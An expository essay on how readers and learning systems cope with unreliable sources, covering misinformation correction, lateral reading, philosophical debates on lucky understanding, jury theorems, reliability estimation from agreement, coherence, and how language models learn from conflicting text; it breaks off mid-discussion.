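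Recent experiments suggest that repeating an error does not make readers remember it better, as some writers fear it will. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a 2026 study of eye movements, readers relied less on a retracted claim when the correction reminded them of it. The order in which the error and the truth appear matters little. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments, with 1,046 participants, in which putting the error between two statements of the truth and simply stating the error first worked equally well.

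Refutation texts can also help the history writer who cannot ask readers what puzzles them. If enough readers share Nora's mistake about Louis XVI, the writer can mention it and explain why it is wrong.

### Documents that disagree

When documents conflict, a reader has to decide which to believe. In 1991, the psychologist Sam Wineburg asked eight historians and eight high-school students to think aloud as they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American War of Independence. The accounts disagreed about matters such as who fired first.

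The historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, and the students 31% of the time. The historians also compared the documents with one another and asked what was happening at the time and place of writing. The students tended to read the documents simply for information, and many trusted the textbook extract, which the historians ranked near the bottom. Knowing more about the battle cannot fully explain the difference, since some of the historians worked on quite different subjects.

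Hey and colleagues' experiment suggests one reason the historians' habit is useful. A reader who knows from the first line that a British officer wrote the account can discount it while she is still forming her picture of the battle.

The same habit can fail online, where a page may give little or misleading information about who is behind it. Wineburg and Sarah McGrew later compared ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged unfamiliar websites. Many of the historians and students stayed on the page, where a professional design or an official-sounding name misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, and reached better conclusions in less time.

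People can learn to read laterally. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compares 136 students whose civics course included lessons in lateral reading with 94 who took the usual course. Students rated how often they looked into who published a website, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The average rose from 3.01 to 3.53 in the first group and from 2.76 to 2.97 in the second. Students' reports of their own habits are not very reliable, but those who had the lessons also read laterally more often on test problems and judged more of the material correctly. In a later trial with 499 high-school students, Wineburg and colleagues found that six lessons improved students' judgments of real web pages.

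Lateral reading helps people choose whom to believe, but a student who correctly dismisses a website about vaccines may still have no idea how vaccines work. Fact-checkers who leave a page also rely on what other people have written about its publisher, so the method helps little when nobody reliable has looked into the source.

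## When is understanding drawn from unreliable sources a matter of luck?

Suppose a student finds a history book, can learn nothing about who wrote it, and believes it anyway. Everything in it happens to be true, but most of the other books on the shelf are wrong, and she would have believed any of them just as readily. Philosophers usually conclude that she is too lucky to know about the events the book describes, but they disagree about whether she understands them.

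### Three lucky learners

Jonathan Kvanvig introduced such a case in 2003. As Grimm retells it, a reader picks up a textbook on Native American history and studies the chapter on how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains. The book is accurate, and she can then answer any question about the subject from memory. But most other books on the Comanche are full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer this one. Kvanvig thinks she lacks knowledge but has understanding. In his view, understanding requires only that she have true beliefs and see how they explain one another, regardless of how she acquired them.

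In another house fire case, from Duncan Pritchard, a man comes home to find his house in flames. *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (Khalifa 2013) calls him Nero. He asks a fire officer what happened, and she correctly tells him that a faulty breaker box started the fire. Most of the people nearby in fire officers' uniforms are on their way to a costume party. Nero could easily have asked one of them instead, and would have believed a false answer. Pritchard thinks Nero understands why his house burned down but does not know why.

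In an example from Alison Hills, a school receives a faulty batch of history textbooks and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads about Stalin's killings and sees why he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands this even though she does not know it. In a 2010 passage that Riaz quotes, Hills is inclined to say the same even if the pupil's own textbook was extremely inaccurate, as long as it happened to be right about Stalin.

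The pupil depends less on luck than the other two. She relies on the book for the facts about the killings, but she can see for herself that killing so many people is evil. Nero relies on the fire officer for the explanation itself.

### Luck in the surroundings and luck in between

Pritchard would not go as far as Hills, because he distinguishes two kinds of luck. Suppose a shepherd mistakes a shaggy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a sheep is hidden behind the dog. The luck comes between his belief and the fact, since the hidden sheep played no part in forming his belief. By contrast, a driver who sees a real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts is looking at the barn her belief is about. Her luck lies in her surroundings, and Pritchard calls it environmental luck.

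Pritchard holds that environmental luck and luck between belief and fact both rule out knowledge, but that only the second rules out understanding. Nero's luck is environmental, because the officer he asked had found out what caused the fire. If Nero had instead asked a partygoer who guessed that it was the breaker box, he would have had the same true belief, but in Pritchard's view he would not have understood.

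A principle called safety explains what the two kinds of luck have in common. Roughly, a belief is safe if a person who formed it in the same way would still have been right in most situations that could easily have arisen, and in all of the very closest ones. The shepherd's belief is unsafe because the sheep could easily have been elsewhere, and the driver's because she could easily have been looking at a fake.

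With books, whether a belief is safe depends largely on what counts as forming it in "the same way". The student could not easily have gone wrong if her method was to read this particular book, but she would usually have gone wrong if it was to take a book from the shelf and believe it. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, describes the method broadly, as believing what one is told. A hearer's beliefs are then reliable only if either there are no false statements she might easily come across or she has an "effective filter" that would stop her from believing them. The student has no filter and a shelf of bad books, so her belief is unsafe, and the dispute is over whether that matters to understanding.

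### Where the book got its facts

Kvanvig does not say how the accurate Comanche book came to be accurate. Grimm thinks the answer depends on this, so he separates the quality of a source from the quality of its surroundings. A good source is more likely than not to be right about the subject. Surroundings are good when most of the sources within easy reach are good. For example, if only one person in twelve at a crossroads knows the way, a traveller who asks for directions there is in bad surroundings, even if she happens to ask that person.

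Suppose first that the book is a bad source. In an explanation Grimm invented, its author claims that the Comanche succeeded because living by barter made them competitive and cunning, and so good at war. The claim is true in this case, but the author based it on a single example and ignored every other possible influence. Grimm argues that the author does not understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and that it is hard to see how a reader could then learn this from the book.

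Grimm says the same about a book that offers no explanations, only claims that a negligent reporter made up and that all turn out to be true. A reader who pieces them together has accomplished something, but Grimm denies that the reader thereby understands the Comanche. In his most extreme version, lightning strikes a swamp and produces a perfect copy of an accurate history book. Its readers might understand how the parts of the story fit together, or how things would be for some possible tribe, but nobody ever connected the story to the real tribe.

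We can't conclude that the reader lacks understanding just because the author does. Malfatti's climate change denier, Lilith, gave her pupils an understanding that she lacked. But Lilith was passing on the work of climate scientists, whereas the invented history isn't based on anyone's research. Grimm's argument still works if it requires only that the account depend in some way on someone who found out the facts.

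Even so, Grimm cannot appeal to the usual test of understanding. A true explanation leads to right answers about new cases no matter who invented it, so the reader of the invented history could have all six of the abilities by which Hills identifies understanding. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists of those abilities therefore has reason to side with Hills about the inaccurate textbook. To side with Grimm, one has to say that understanding also requires a connection to the facts, even though the learner may be unable to detect that connection.

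If the book is a good source in bad surroundings, Grimm accepts that the reader may understand, but thinks that she may also know. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick one of six books at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book says Vienna. When Hawthorne asks people how many of the children know the capital, they count the child who read "Vienna", even though that child picked the right book by luck.

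Grimm points out that this verdict weakens if the answers in all six books came from a Ouija board, or if the child has already read 20 books full of falsehoods and believed every word. But he thinks judgments about understanding weaken along with judgments about knowledge. If he is right, Kvanvig's example fails to separate understanding from knowledge, however one fills in the details.

### Does Nero know, and does he understand?

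One of Khalifa's objections to Pritchard's case is that Nero may know the cause of the fire after all. Suppose the mask of the bank robber Jesse James slips and a bystander recognises him. The bystander would have seen nothing if he had stood a little further along the street, but he still knows who robbed the bank. He was lucky to get his evidence, and Pritchard accepts that this kind of luck doesn't prevent knowledge. Khalifa thinks Nero was likewise lucky only in getting his evidence from the fire officer and not from a partygoer.

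The comparison is imperfect because a bystander in the wrong place would have formed no belief about the robber, while Nero would have formed a false one about the fire. But Hawthorne's children would also have formed false beliefs, and people still credit the lucky one with knowledge.

Khalifa also objects that Nero may not understand. He thinks that understanding requires the ability to evaluate explanations reliably, which means ruling out rival explanations that could easily have been true. He compares two people to show that this ability differs from being good at judging sources. Tommy can tell real fire officers from fake ones but would believe any explanation a real one gave him. Mira cannot tell the officers apart, but she recognises the right explanation of a fire whoever offers it. Mira clearly understands, and Khalifa thinks it at least doubtful that Tommy does. Nero seems to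 have neither Tommy's ability nor Mira's.

This standard is high. In Malfatti's Sherlock Holmes example, Watson sees how the orangutan theory explains the murder but takes Holmes's word that the other theories are worse. It would be harsh to say he understands nothing. Khalifa allows for this by saying that laypeople need to rule out fewer explanations than scientists do, and that a person who can rule out very few has only modest understanding. He concludes that lucky understanding, if it exists, is always worse than the understanding the person would have if she also had knowledge. A later paper, *Reassessing lucky understanding*, argues instead that someone can have the highest degree of understanding of why something is so even though environmental luck made her beliefs true, and that only luck between belief and fact necessarily makes understanding worse.

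In *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, Boyd argues that whether someone understands depends on her picture of how several things are related, whereas whether she knows something depends on a single belief. He therefore thinks both sides have tested the wrong thing. On his view, she can understand even if some of her individual beliefs are lucky, but not if the whole picture could easily have been wrong.

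The quality of the other Comanche books matters less than what they are wrong about. If they merely got some dates wrong, a reader who had picked one of them would still have learned roughly the right explanation, but if they gave the wrong causes, her whole picture would have been different.

### What ordinary people say

Most of these arguments rest on what seems right to say about a case. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested what people without training in philosophy would say. In one experiment, 82 adults read about Rebecca, who learns about the Comanche from an accurate history book. Some read that she chose it from many reliable books. Others read that she was reaching for one of many inaccurate books when someone else took it, so she settled for the only accurate one. All the participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether she knew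 and whether she understood why the Comanche dominated the plains, and did the same for the history as a whole.

The luck made no significant difference (*p* = 0.42). The researchers excluded anyone who could not say afterwards whether most of the books were mistaken, so the remaining participants had not overlooked the luck. In both versions, people were slightly more willing to say that Rebecca knew than that she understood. Kvanvig's view would predict the opposite for the lucky version.

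In another experiment, with 98 adults, the luck affected the source. Some participants read that Rebecca's book was written by an author who had taken powerful drugs and hallucinated facts about the Comanche that all happened to be true. They gave Rebecca lower ratings for knowing why, understanding why and understanding the history than people who read about a careful author did. Their ratings for knowing the history were not significantly lower (*p* = 0.12). When 107 other people had to choose whether Rebecca "really" knew and understood or "only thought" she did, those who read about the hallucinating author split about evenly.

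Three experiments on other subjects gave similar results. In the largest, 154 people read Grimm's example of Becky, who sees a chestnut burst as a blacksmith's hammer hits it. The blacksmith usually times his blows so that the heat of the anvil bursts the nut first, but this time the hammer bursts it. Grimm denies that Becky understands why the chestnut burst, but participants gave her about as much credit as if nothing unusual had happened. When Becky had only hallucinated events that matched the real ones, ratings of both her knowledge and her understanding fell to around the middle of the scale. Both ratings fell only slightly even for a man whom lightning had created in a swamp with true beliefs about Mercury's orbit.

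Over the five experiments, people seem to object much more to a source with no connection to the facts than to bad surroundings. This fits Grimm's treatment of the Comanche book better than Kvanvig's or Pritchard's, although it conflicts with what Grimm says about Becky. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed real differences between knowledge and understanding. Wilkenfeld and colleagues also excluded 133 people from the chestnut experiment, nearly as many as they kept, mostly for wrong answers about the story. People's use of the word "understands" cannot settle what understanding is, but it does weaken an argument that relies on everyone finding it obvious that lucky readers understand without knowing.

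### Four readers of the same account

The views are easier to compare if the learners differ only in how they found their books. Suppose four people in a town want to know why the Comanche dominated the plains, and most of the town's books give the wrong causes. All four come to believe the same true account and can explain it equally well.

One reader took a book at random that happened to be by an expert. Another compared many books and rejected the explanations that did not fit the evidence. A third believed whatever she found on a shelf that a careful librarian had cleared of bad books. The fourth had only books whose authors were mostly guessing. He picked statements from different books and by chance kept the true ones.

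| How the reader got the account | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm | Khalifa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked a good book by chance | Understands but doesn't know | Understands but doesn't know | Probably both, unless she has swallowed many false books | May know, but understands only as far as she can rule out rival explanations |
| Cross-checked many books | Both | Both | Both | Both, with the best understanding of the four |
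| Used the librarian's shelf | Both | Both | Both | May know, but her understanding is limited in the same way as the lucky picker's |
| Assembled it from mostly false books | Understands but doesn't know | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Hills's remark about the inaccurate textbook suggests that she would say all four have understanding. Boyd would say that the reader who picked a book by chance lacks it, since the other books would have given her a wrong picture of the causes.

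The reader with the mostly false books is the hardest to judge, because the description leaves open how he chose what to keep. If he kept the true statements by chance, only Kvanvig and Hills have reason to say he understands. But he might have known enough about warfare and trade to see that most of the explanations could not be right. He would then resemble Mira, who recognises the right explanation even when an impostor gives it, or the detective who solves a theft from the reports of witnesses who cannot explain it. On Khalifa's view, he could understand the matter better than the librarian's reader, who has never had to reject anything.

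### Does skill in choosing sources remove the luck?

Fricker is concerned with knowledge, not understanding, but she explains why luck in finding a source might be harmless. Someone who reaches the chemist just before it closes has still got her medicine. In the same way, Fricker thinks, a hearer who happens to ask the right person has still got what that person knows. She compares three situations in which a hearer learns the truth but could easily have learned something false:

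1. The speaker is right only by chance.
2. The speaker knows the answer to this question, but would have answered a similar question confidently and wrongly.
3. The speaker is reliable, but everyone else nearby is not.

Fricker thinks the hearer gains no knowledge from the speaker who is right by chance, because that speaker has no knowledge to pass on. She thinks the hearer does gain knowledge in the other two situations, most clearly when one reliable speaker is among many unreliable ones.

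To explain these verdicts, Fricker proposes "approved-list reliabilism". People keep a rough list of ways of getting knowledge, such as seeing, remembering and being told by someone who knows. A method gets on the list because people believe it is generally reliable. A listed method gives knowledge whenever it works normally and leads to a true belief, even if the surroundings on that occasion are unusually bad. So the reader who picked a good book by chance knows what she read in it, while the reader who combined lucky guesses doesn't have knowledge.

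The second situation matters for anyone who reads books of mixed quality. An author might have studied the Comanche horse trade for years and invented the rest of the book. Most of the book is false, but on Fricker's view a reader can still gain knowledge from the chapter on horses. This depends on whether the author knew that the particular claim is true, and the proportion of true statements in the book is at best a clue to that.

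This theory treats the luck as irrelevant, but only when the bad surroundings are unusual. Fricker says a driver passing through a county of fake barns can know she sees a real one, but someone who has always lived among fakes she cannot detect lacks the ability to recognise barns by sight. If the same is true of books, a reader who has only ever used a bad library cannot appeal to the general reliability of books, since believing a book is not a reliable method where she lives.

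It is also unclear whether being told an explanation counts as a way of coming to understand. Hearers often fail to understand even when they trust the speaker and the speaker understands, as with the lectures that left Gordon puzzled. But if a hearer does grasp an explanation from someone who understood it, Fricker's reasoning suggests that she should not lose credit for doing so just because she might have asked someone else.

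Skill, unlike the approved list, can make a belief safe, and someone else's skill can remove the luck as completely as the reader's own. A reader who compares books well would have rejected most of the false accounts within her reach. The librarian's reader would not have rejected them, but the librarian's skill would have kept her from coming across them. Fricker imagines a person who believes everything she hears but has a guardian angel who corrects every falsehood. The angel makes her beliefs reliable, and a good librarian can do the same for a reader within one library.

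Fricker calls a method robustly reliable if it would work in many different environments. The reader who relies on the librarian will be easy to fool as soon as she moves to another town, while the reader who can compare books can still use her skill there. This makes the second reader better off, even if both understand the Comanche equally well today.

The careful librarian may also have thrown away books that could have helped her readers understand. Khalifa thinks understanding requires the ability to learn why rival explanations fail, and a reader who never comes across one has little chance to do that. A librarian who wanted her readers to understand the Comanche might keep one of the bad books on the shelf, with a note explaining what is wrong with it.

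The reader who compares books also depends on other people, because comparing the books would not have revealed a mistake that their authors had all copied from the same writer.

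## How can a learner tell good sources from bad without an outside check?

A reader who compares several books will usually believe what most of them say. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this is a good method. Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such sources the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and Condorcet proved that this percentage approaches 100% as the number of sources grows.

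Condorcet's jury theorem requires each source to be right more often than not. If three independent sources are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. Independence matters as much, because if every source copies one that is right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, however many there are.

Partial copying can be almost as bad as complete copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model in which each person copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, would be right 70% of the time on their own. If people copy less than about 29% of the time, most of a large crowd will still be right when the leader is wrong. If they copy more often, even a huge crowd does no better than the leader alone.

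Sources can also share errors without copying each other. Two historians who have never met may both rely on the same forged letter. When many people judge the same evidence, their majority view is only about as reliable as the evidence. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, adding more judges will not raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

Another drawback of counting votes is that it treats all sources alike. Suppose a reader has three independent sources on her town's history: a guidebook that is right 90% of the time, a newspaper that is right 80% of the time and a neighbour who is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 87.6% of the time, slightly less often than the guidebook alone. She would do better to follow the guidebook even when the other two disagree, but she can't tell this because she doesn't know how reliable any of them is.

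### Working out reliability from agreement

A learner can judge her sources by how often they agree with one another, with almost no need to check their answers. This assumes that she asks them many yes-or-no questions, that their errors are independent, and that each source errs equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. Each source's score is twice its accuracy, minus one, so a source that is always right scores 1, one that guesses scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The guidebook scores 0.8, the newspaper 0.6 and the neighbour 0.2.

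If each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong answer as −1, a source's score is its average mark. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their marks multiply to +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average of these products is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, which the learner can observe. Because the errors are independent, this average also equals the product of the two sources' scores.

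| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidebook and newspaper | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Guidebook and neighbour | 58% | 42% | 0.16 |
| Newspaper and neighbour | 56% | 44% | 0.12 |

To find the guidebook's score, she multiplies the two differences that involve the guidebook and divides by the remaining one: 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64. The scores of the newspaper and the neighbour cancel out, which leaves the square of the guidebook's score. The square root is 0.8, so the guidebook is right 90% of the time.

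However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Sources that were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as these do. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to label training data for machine learning, and notes that it gives the scores only "up to sign". *Embroid* (2023) removes the ambiguity by assuming that every source is better than chance. It is enough to assume that most are, because a source that is usually wrong will then disagree with the others more often than it agrees, which identifies it.

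So the reader still needs outside information, but very little. If she had no idea which solution was right, then checked one answer and found that the guidebook got it right, the correct solution would be nine times as likely as the reversed one.

She also needs many questions. With only 100, chance could easily reduce the 0.12 to 0.02, and the calculation would then give the guidebook an impossible score of nearly 2. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the calculation for every possible trio of sources and taking the mean or median.

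Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already developed a more general method for handling errors in patients' records. It allows for more than two possible answers and for observers who make some mistakes more often than others. It starts with provisional answers, such as those of the majority, and estimates each observer's error rates as if these were correct. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the better observers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A tutorial at the computational linguistics conference EACL (2021) applied the method to people's judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. It was right about 93% of the time, three percentage points more than the majority. The tutorial also notes that the method is weaker when some questions are hard for everyone, because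 errors on those questions are not independent.

All these methods require the learner to know which source gave which answer. *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) shows why this knowledge is valuable. If one source in ten is wrong half the time and the rest are always right, a statement of unknown origin has a 5% chance of being wrong. Once the learner knows the origin, the chance is either 50% or zero.

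Capstick and colleagues used such labels to train image-recognition networks. Networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorise errors, so early in training they fit data from bad sources less well. The researchers' method gradually reduces how much the network learns from those sources. In one test, four of the ten sources labelled their pictures at random. Ordinary training gave 57.5% accuracy and the new method gave 62.7%, compared with about 68% when all the sources were good. The method needs no information about which sources are bad, but it would presumably also penalise a good source that disagreed with a misinformed majority.

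### When the sources share their mistakes

Calculating accuracy from agreement can fail when one source copies another. Suppose the newspaper starts printing whatever the neighbour says. The two always agree, so the difference for that pair is 1, while the difference for each paired with the guidebook is 0.16. The same calculation then implies that the newspaper and the neighbour are right 100% of the time and the guidebook only 58%, although the guidebook is still right 90% of the time and the other two 60%.

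Adding a fourth source can reveal the problem. Suppose a museum is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest. The reader multiplies the difference for the guidebook and newspaper by the difference for the neighbour and museum. She then multiplies the difference for the guidebook and museum by the difference for the newspaper and neighbour. If all four sources were independent, both results would equal the product of the four scores. Here they are 0.019 and 0.48, so some of the sources cannot be independent.

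This check fails if all the sources share the same mistakes. Suppose everyone who writes about the town learned its history from one schoolteacher. If they misremember her lessons independently, the figures will fit together perfectly, but the scores will measure how faithfully each source repeats the teacher. A reader can use agreement to estimate how closely sources follow a common source, but has to assume that this common source is accurate.

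### Learning a rule from examples that are partly wrong

Learners often want a general rule, not just answers to particular questions. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers by sight. Inspectors search every traveller for a while and record who was smuggling, but each record has the same probability *n* of being wrong. The official considers many possible rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest records.

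With enough records, this works as long as *n*, the share of records that are wrong, is below one half. The correct rule disagrees with the records at rate *n*, because it disagrees only when they are wrong. A rule that is wrong about a share *d* of travellers disagrees at rate *n* + *d*(1 − 2*n*). If the records are perfect, a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with them 20 percentage points more often than the correct rule does. If 30% of the records are wrong, the gap shrinks to 8 points, and if 45% are wrong, to 2 points.

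Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many examples, so the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*n*)², which is 6.25 when 30% of the records are wrong and 100 when 45% are. *Randomized hypotheses and minimum disagreement hypotheses for learning with noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues, 1997) shows that no method can do much better in general. The official doesn't need to know the error rate, because the rate at which the best rule disagrees with the records is a good estimate of it. But the official must assume that fewer than half the records are wrong, much as the town reader had to assume that most of her sources were better than chance.

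Shared errors favour a particular wrong rule, so they don't cancel out as random errors do. Suppose the inspectors nearly always miss contraband in instrument cases. They might be wrong about only 1% of travellers, but the official will conclude that musicians are honest, and further records will only strengthen this belief. Angluin and Laird give a numerical example in which some kinds of example attract more errors than others. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the examples and a wrong one with 47.2%, so a learner with unlimited data would choose the wrong rule.

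Deliberate errors do even more harm. If a learner wants a rule that is wrong about at most 5% of cases, an adversary can prevent this by controlling slightly under 5% of the examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a learner whose rule gives some answers at random can tolerate more, but only up to about 9%. So a learner who could cope with random errors in 45% of the examples may fail when an adversary controls fewer than 10% of them.

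### Is coherence a sign of truth?

Books contain more than answers to the same questions, and readers also judge them by how well their claims fit together, which philosophers call coherence. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they could have told so many different false ones.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit 10% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names a man, the probability that he is guilty is 10%. If two independent witnesses name him, it is 55%, and if three do, it is 93%. These witnesses are usually wrong, but their agreement is strong evidence because they rarely name the same wrong person.

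Laurence BonJour went further in 1985 and claimed that such agreement would be convincing even if no single report deserved any credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains how Michael Huemer, and later Erik Olsson in a more general form, proved him wrong. If a report is equally likely whether or not the man is guilty, it doesn't change the probability of his guilt, and neither does any number of independent reports like it. In the example, witnesses who pick suspects entirely at random leave the probability at 1% even if they all pick the same man.

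The proof depends on a strict definition of independence, which Huemer later rejected. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that such results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. If two witnesses both mention, unprompted, that the robber wore one green glove, their agreement suggests that they saw him and that the rest of their testimony is therefore worth considering. But a reader can conclude this only if she already thinks that people who agree on such details may have seen the same thing.

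More coherence does not always make a set of reports more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) prove this in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. They compare two sets of three statements, each reported by independent witnesses. A witness with a reliability of 0.9 is a tenth as likely to make a report if it is false as if it is true. At a reliability of 0.5, the witness is half as likely to.

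| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the reports:** all three true | 5% | 5% |
| one false | 30% | 20% |
| two false | 10% | 70% |
| all three false | 55% | 5% |
| **After the reports:** all three true, reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| all three true, reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Good witnesses seldom make two false reports, so the main risk is a single false one, which is more likely in set A. With poor witnesses, two false reports are a serious possibility, and set B is then less likely to be true than set A. So whichever set we call more coherent is less likely to be true at one of these two levels of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who give identical reports but may or may not be reliable. Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, adds that coherence, however it is measured, is not a sure sign of reliable witnesses either.

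These proofs rule out a law without exceptions, but coherence may still be a good rule of thumb. The differences in Bovens and Hartmann's example are small, and Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that more coherent sets are usually more probable too. Hartmann and Trpin argue in *Why Coherence Matters* that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when people lack more direct evidence. It may be most useful for detecting errors. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, model agents who take a drop in coherence as a sign that something has gone wrong, even if they can't tell what. The absence of a drop is less informative, since a novel can be perfectly coherent without being true.

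### Is an explanation easier to test than a fact?

A reader has more ways to catch a false explanation than a false isolated fact, because an explanation has more consequences. The claim that Frida Kahlo died in 1954 has few consequences that a reader could check. But the rule that explains why ammonia is polar also implies that water is polar and that carbon dioxide, whose molecule is straight and symmetrical, is not. A reader can look up these and dozens of other molecules.

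Angluin and Laird's account of learning from reliable examples shows how quickly such checks rule out bad explanations. An explanation that gives the wrong answer in 20% of cases has about an 11% chance of surviving ten random checks and a 1% chance of surviving twenty. A reader who considers many explanations runs a greater risk that a bad one will survive by luck, but the number of checks needed to offset that risk grows slowly. With a thousand candidates, 55 checks are enough to be 98% sure that none this bad has survived. With a million, 89 are enough. If the checks themselves come from unreliable books, the reader needs more of them.

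However, the checks must be a fair sample. A textbook's own examples are not, because its author chose cases that fit the explanation. Passing the checks shows only that the explanation gives the right answers. Epicycles passed many checks in the Middle Ages, although the mechanism was wrong. To test the mechanism, an astronomer would have needed a case where a rival theory made a different prediction.

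Being easier to test also does not make an explanation more likely to be true initially. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used this point to argue that a more coherent set of beliefs is not always more likely to be true. In a simpler example, someone hears that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, and then that Tweety is a penguin. The third statement explains the other two and makes the set more coherent, but all three statements are less likely to be true together than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that the comparison should include the fact that somebody reported the third statement, and showed that the larger, more coherent set can then be more probable than the smaller one. So an explanation is initially less probable because it claims more, but it can overcome this if it comes from a credible source or passes tests that a false one would probably fail.

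Testing an explanation can also reveal errors that its sources share. If every book copied a mistaken account of the Comanche's success from one writer, a reader may still be able to check it against the price of horses in New Mexico, which Spanish officials recorded independently of that writer. To do so, she has to work out what the account implies about those prices, which none of the books discusses, so she must already understand the account well enough to apply it to a new case.

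## What do language models learn from text that disagrees with itself?

A historian can check an account of the Comanche against the price of horses, but a language model in training has only its corpus. The corpus may contain thousands of pages on one subject by writers who contradict one another, with little to show which of them are right.

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, many of which are only parts of words.) In pretraining, the first main stage of training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts it to make the words the writers actually used more probable. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.07 bits for a probability of 95% and 4.3 bits for 5%. The average penalty is lowest when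 the model's probabilities match how often writers use each word, whether or not the writers are right, so if a writer is about to say that the Earth is flat, the best prediction is "flat".

Suppose two sources answer yes-or-no questions about a town's history. Source A supplies two thirds of the text and is right 95% of the time, while source B supplies the rest and is right 20% of the time. If a model cannot distinguish the sources, it will learn to give the true answer a probability of 70%, because that is how often the text contains it (2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 20%). If it can, it will learn 95% for A's pages and 20% for B's.

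| What the model can tell | Probability of the true answer | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| Whether the previous answer on the page was true | 88% if it was, 28% if not | 0.63 bits |
| Which source wrote the page | 95% for A, 20% for B | 0.43 bits |

The middle row covers the case where each page comes from a single source, so one answer helps predict the next. If one answer on a page is false, the page probably comes from B.

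Recognising the source halves the penalty, so training strongly rewards it. But on B's pages, the model that recognises the source gives the true answer a much lower probability than the blind model does, because it has learned to predict B's mistakes. Its answer to a question may therefore depend on whose writing the question resembles.

### Do models pick up on sources?

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on examples much like the middle row of the table. Each example contained two statements, either both correct or both random. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the models had memorised the correct answers and predicted them even after a false statement. They began to separate true from false first statements internally only after about 7,500 batches, and then became less confident of the correct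 answer after a false one. This order makes sense because a model can't detect that a statement departs from the usual answer until it has learned the usual answer.

A much larger model, Llama 3 8B, was also sensitive to false statements. When Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete a sentence about which language someone speaks, the right answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones.

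They also looked for evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as false. The result is therefore weak evidence that writers who make one mistake tend to make others.

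Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offered an earlier explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggested that models group similar sources into "personas", for example because the sources write formally and agree on many facts. If most members of a persona are truthful, a model can expect another member to be truthful even on a subject it has never seen that member write about.

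To test this, they invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, and writers who tended to use one meaning or the other. In one corpus, some writers were truthful about nearly everything. The model then predicted that a new writer with a truthful record would also be right about an operator the writer had never used. In another corpus, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators. The model had still seen the true meaning of every operator, but it now tended to predict false answers for the most truthful new writer. So even when a corpus contains the truth about each subject, its truthful sources must also have something in common that the model can detect.

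Besides predicting what a source will say, a model might learn more from a source with a good record. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, then trained a model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements of who each alias stood for. Every statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with one tag always fitted the questions and answers, and statements with the other never did.

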